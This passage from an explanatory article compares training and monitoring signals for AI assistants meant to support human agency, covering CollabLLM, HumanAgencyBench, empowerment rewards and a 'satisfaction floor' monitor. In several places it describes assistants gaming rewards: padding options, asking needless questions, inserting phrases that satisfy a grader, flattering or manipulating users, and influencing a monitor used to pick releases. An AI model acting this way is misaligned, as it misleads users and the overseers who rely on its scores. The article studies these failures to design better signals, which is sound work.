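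Because the task description is fixed in advance, the assistant would gain nothing by talking the user into wanting something easier or by helping her realise that she wants something else. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games in which empowerment replaces the person's unknown reward. This removes the need for a task description, but it also removes any check that the help served her purpose.

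### Rewards from simulated future turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a chat assistant in much the way that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. For each possible reply, they simulate how the conversation might continue and reward the reply according to the result. If g is the user's goal and t is a whole conversation, the reward is the average over simulated continuations of

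$$R(t\mid g) = S(t,g) - \min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1) + J(t).$$

S compares the finished work with a reference solution. The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. J is a score from 0 to 1 that another language model gives for qualities such as engagement.

Suppose a request for code has two equally likely meanings. If the assistant guesses, it is right half the time, so S averages 0.5. If it asks first, S is zero for that turn because there is no code yet, but S might average 0.9 one turn later. Ignoring the other two terms, a reward for the immediate reply favours guessing, while a reward that includes later turns favours asking. Wu and colleagues tried looking one, two and three turns ahead and judged that two gave the best balance between performance and computation.

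They trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated document editing, coding and mathematics tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Averaged over the three tasks, the trained model performed 18.5% better and scored 46.3% higher for interactivity than the same model instructed to ask questions. These gains are relative. Accuracy in mathematics, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of code that passed its tests rose from 11% to 13%. The larger gain in interactivity is less surprising, because J already rewarded engagement.

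Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people recruited online to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person exchanged at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Wu and colleagues report that their assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and that people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. With the trained assistant, 56.9% of people rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% for the original. The writers rated their own documents, so the ratings don't show whether readers would have preferred the documents written with the trained assistant.

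In the comments, one person said that the trained assistant made them think of things they had never considered, while another complained about having to repeat information. In a separate test of question answering, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it also asked unnecessarily on 28% of questions that were already clear, up from 10%.

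An empowerment reward could make this worse because it also rewards needless questions, such as which of two equally attractive fonts to use. In CollabLLM, the same question lengthens the conversation without improving S, so it raises the reward only if the judge finds it engaging enough to outweigh the length penalty. But the penalty is capped at 1, so once a conversation reaches that cap, further questions add nothing to it.

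The method also inherits the weaknesses of its simulated user, and it needs a reference solution for every training task. A stored article can serve as the reference for an editing task, but no reference solution exists for a personal decision such as whether to move to another city.

### Grading replies for their support of agency

Another approach is to list behaviours that seem to support human agency and grade each reply against the list. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, built such a test for six behaviours. They define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. The table gives the average scores of 25 language models, all from 2025 or earlier:

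| Behaviour | What each test contains | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | A choice between an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | A plea for the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
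| Encourage Learning | A student's question that asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | An invitation to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

A language model wrote 3,000 candidate tests for each behaviour, and the researchers' program selected 500 varied ones. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. For example, a reply that gives a learner the final answer loses seven points, and one that asks no guiding questions loses four.

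Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models did not always support agency better. Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%.

The o3 grader agreed moderately with people. Sturgeon and colleagues collected ratings of 900 replies from 468 online workers and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The grader scored 0.58 against the workers' average, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others. Some disagreement is inevitable because people differ about what supports agency. For example, a user who knows that her request is ambiguous may still prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question.

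This kind of grader can detect faults that a measure of influence in bits misses. It can recognise false statements, and it rewards teaching, whereas a reward for the user's empowerment while the assistant is present can increase as she loses her own skills. But the grader measures whether a reply follows a rule, not what happens to the user. In the pension example, an assistant that recommended the right plan could lose points for failing to defer an important decision.

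Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not optimise for these scores. Each test covers only one reply to one message, and the behaviour can change with small changes to the prompt. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked clarifying questions, but asked them less often after almost any addition to the prompt, such as a word limit. Training on the scores could also teach an assistant to include a phrase that satisfies the grader, as in the grading errors that Sharma and colleagues found.

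### Using an empowerment measure without maximising it alone

An empowerment measure could supplement these signals as a small extra reward, a filter on training data, a limit on losses, or a way to monitor an assistant in use.

Du and colleagues took the first approach when they gave empowerment a weight of 0.001 in the spacecraft copilot's reward. Wu and colleagues' reward could include a similar term, since they suggest adding other qualities of a conversation, such as clarity. Choosing the weight is difficult. In the pension example, recommending each user's best plan raises the success rate from 33% to 90% but lowers effective empowerment by 1.02 bits. If the reward is the success rate plus c times effective empowerment, good advice scores higher than silence only when c is below about 0.56. Calculating that limit requires knowing which plan is best, and the limit would be different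 for another topic.

A small weight also gives little protection when bits are easy to add. Suppose the term uses potential empowerment and its weight c is 0.01. An assistant that offers 1,024 essay titles instead of one gains 0.1, as much as it would by raising its success rate by ten percentage points. A designer could prevent this by capping the term.

Developers can use the measure as a filter to choose which examples an assistant learns from. Ellis and colleagues use predictability to choose how much of each stored program to keep. A developer of a chat assistant could remove conversations where the assistant took over a decision the user had not handed to it. Filtering is safer when the assistant only imitates what remains, as the code-completion assistant does. In the booking experiment, the assistant was still being trained to win approval, so it learned other ways to win it that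 the filter didn't remove.

A limit on losses gives the assistant no reward for padding menus or asking needless questions, but it has to limit the right quantity. A limit on effective empowerment could forbid the pension advice. A limit on potential empowerment would accept the board of useless switches in place of the rooms a person wants to enter. A limit on goal attainment avoids both problems if the goals are about getting what suits the user. For every goal g on a list, it would require

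$$C_g(\pi) \ge C_g(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \delta.$$

Here $C_g(\pi)$ is the user's chance of attaining g with the assistant, and $C_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is her chance in a reference situation, such as before she began using it. If δ is 0.1, the assistant could not reduce any of these chances by more than ten percentage points, however much it improved the others.

Losses have to be measured against a fixed reference situation. Suppose a user starts with a 90% chance of writing a good letter unaided, and the developer compares each month only with the month before. If the limit allows a drop of nine points a month, her chance could reach zero after ten months without breaking it. The rule would also block commitments that she makes freely, such as signing a lease, unless someone decides which losses are her own choice.

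### Monitoring with the satisfaction floor

A monitor does not change the assistant's reward, so the assistant has no direct incentive to manipulate the monitor. That protection weakens if the developer uses the monitor's score to choose which version to release.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* offers a measurement from ordinary records that suits this purpose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it the satisfaction floor and prove it as Theorem 6.1 of the preprint. It compares P, the share of users who achieve their goal, with the chance rate K/N, where K is the average number of the N listed goals that a conversation satisfies. Goals can overlap, so one conversation may satisfy several. The proof uses only whether each conversation satisfied the goal the user was pursuing.

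For example, a company might sort the requests to its writing assistant into 16 equally common goals. In January, users achieve their goal 80% of the time, and the average conversation satisfies two goals. The chance rate is 2/16, or 12.5%, and the floor is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.125} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.875} \approx 1.72 \text{ bits}.$$

The highest possible value is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The company repeats the measurement in April and July, after two updates:

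| Month | Users who achieve their goal | Goals satisfied per conversation | Chance rate | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 2 | 12.5% | 1.72 bits |
| April | 50% | 2 | 12.5% | 0.60 bits |
| July | 85% | 6 | 37.5% | 0.69 bits |

The floor is about one bit lower in both April and July than in January, but for different reasons. In April, users get what they want less often. In July, they get it more often than in January, but the assistant also makes many changes they may not have asked for. The company has to look at P and K separately to tell these cases apart.

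Someone has to label each conversation with the goal the user was pursuing and with all the listed goals it satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a program can check satisfaction automatically when a goal corresponds to a formal pattern in the log. For most writing, a person or a language model would have to judge whether a goal was satisfied. The user is the best source for her own goal, and ideally she would state it before the assistant replies. If an annotator infers her goal from the finished letter, almost every conversation will look successful. If the company asks her afterwards, an assistant that talked her into a different goal may get credit for satisfying it.

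The labels also have to give each goal equal weight, because the theorem assumes that all goals are equally likely. Suppose 90% of users want a letter shortened, and the assistant shortens every letter whatever they ask. With four possible edits, P is 0.9 and K is 1, so the formula gives 1.37 bits, even though the result is the same for everyone and so carries no information about their goals. Averaging the success rate over goals corrects this. The rate is 100% for shortening and zero for the other three edits, so P becomes 0.25, the chance rate, and the floor is zero.

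With 1,000 labelled conversations, the 95% margin of error on January's success rate would be about 2.5 percentage points. If K were exact, the margin on the floor would be about 0.12 bits, so random error could not explain the fall by April. But the floor is only a bound on how much outcomes reveal about goals, and it depends on the list of goals and how the company divides its logs into conversations.

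### The signals side by side

| Signal | Data needed | Dependence on a model of the user | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approval | Ratings of replies | None with real users, high with simulated ones | Flattery, deception, and manipulation of susceptible users |
| Assistance game | Example goals and a way to score progress towards them | High, because the assistant learns to infer goals from the simulated user's actions | Poor help when people behave unlike the simulation |
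| Simulated future turns | Tasks with reference solutions, and a judge | High, because the simulated user supplies every later turn | Unnecessary and repeated questions |
| Agency grader | Test messages and a grading rubric | Some, because a language model writes the users' messages | Following the rubric without helping the user |
| Effective empowerment | Records of people's actions and later states | No model of goals, but the score changes with people's habits | Penalises good advice that makes choices predictable |
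| Potential empowerment | The likely results of every possible action | Needs a model of what the user can do and perceive | Counts options that the user does not care about |
| Goal attainment | A list of goals and the user's chance of reaching each | High, because it predicts how she would pursue each goal | Depends on how the list divides goals, and on accurate predictions |
| Satisfaction floor, as a monitor | Labels for the goals that users pursued and those that conversations satisfied | None, if users state their own goals | Can be positive even when users always get the wrong result |
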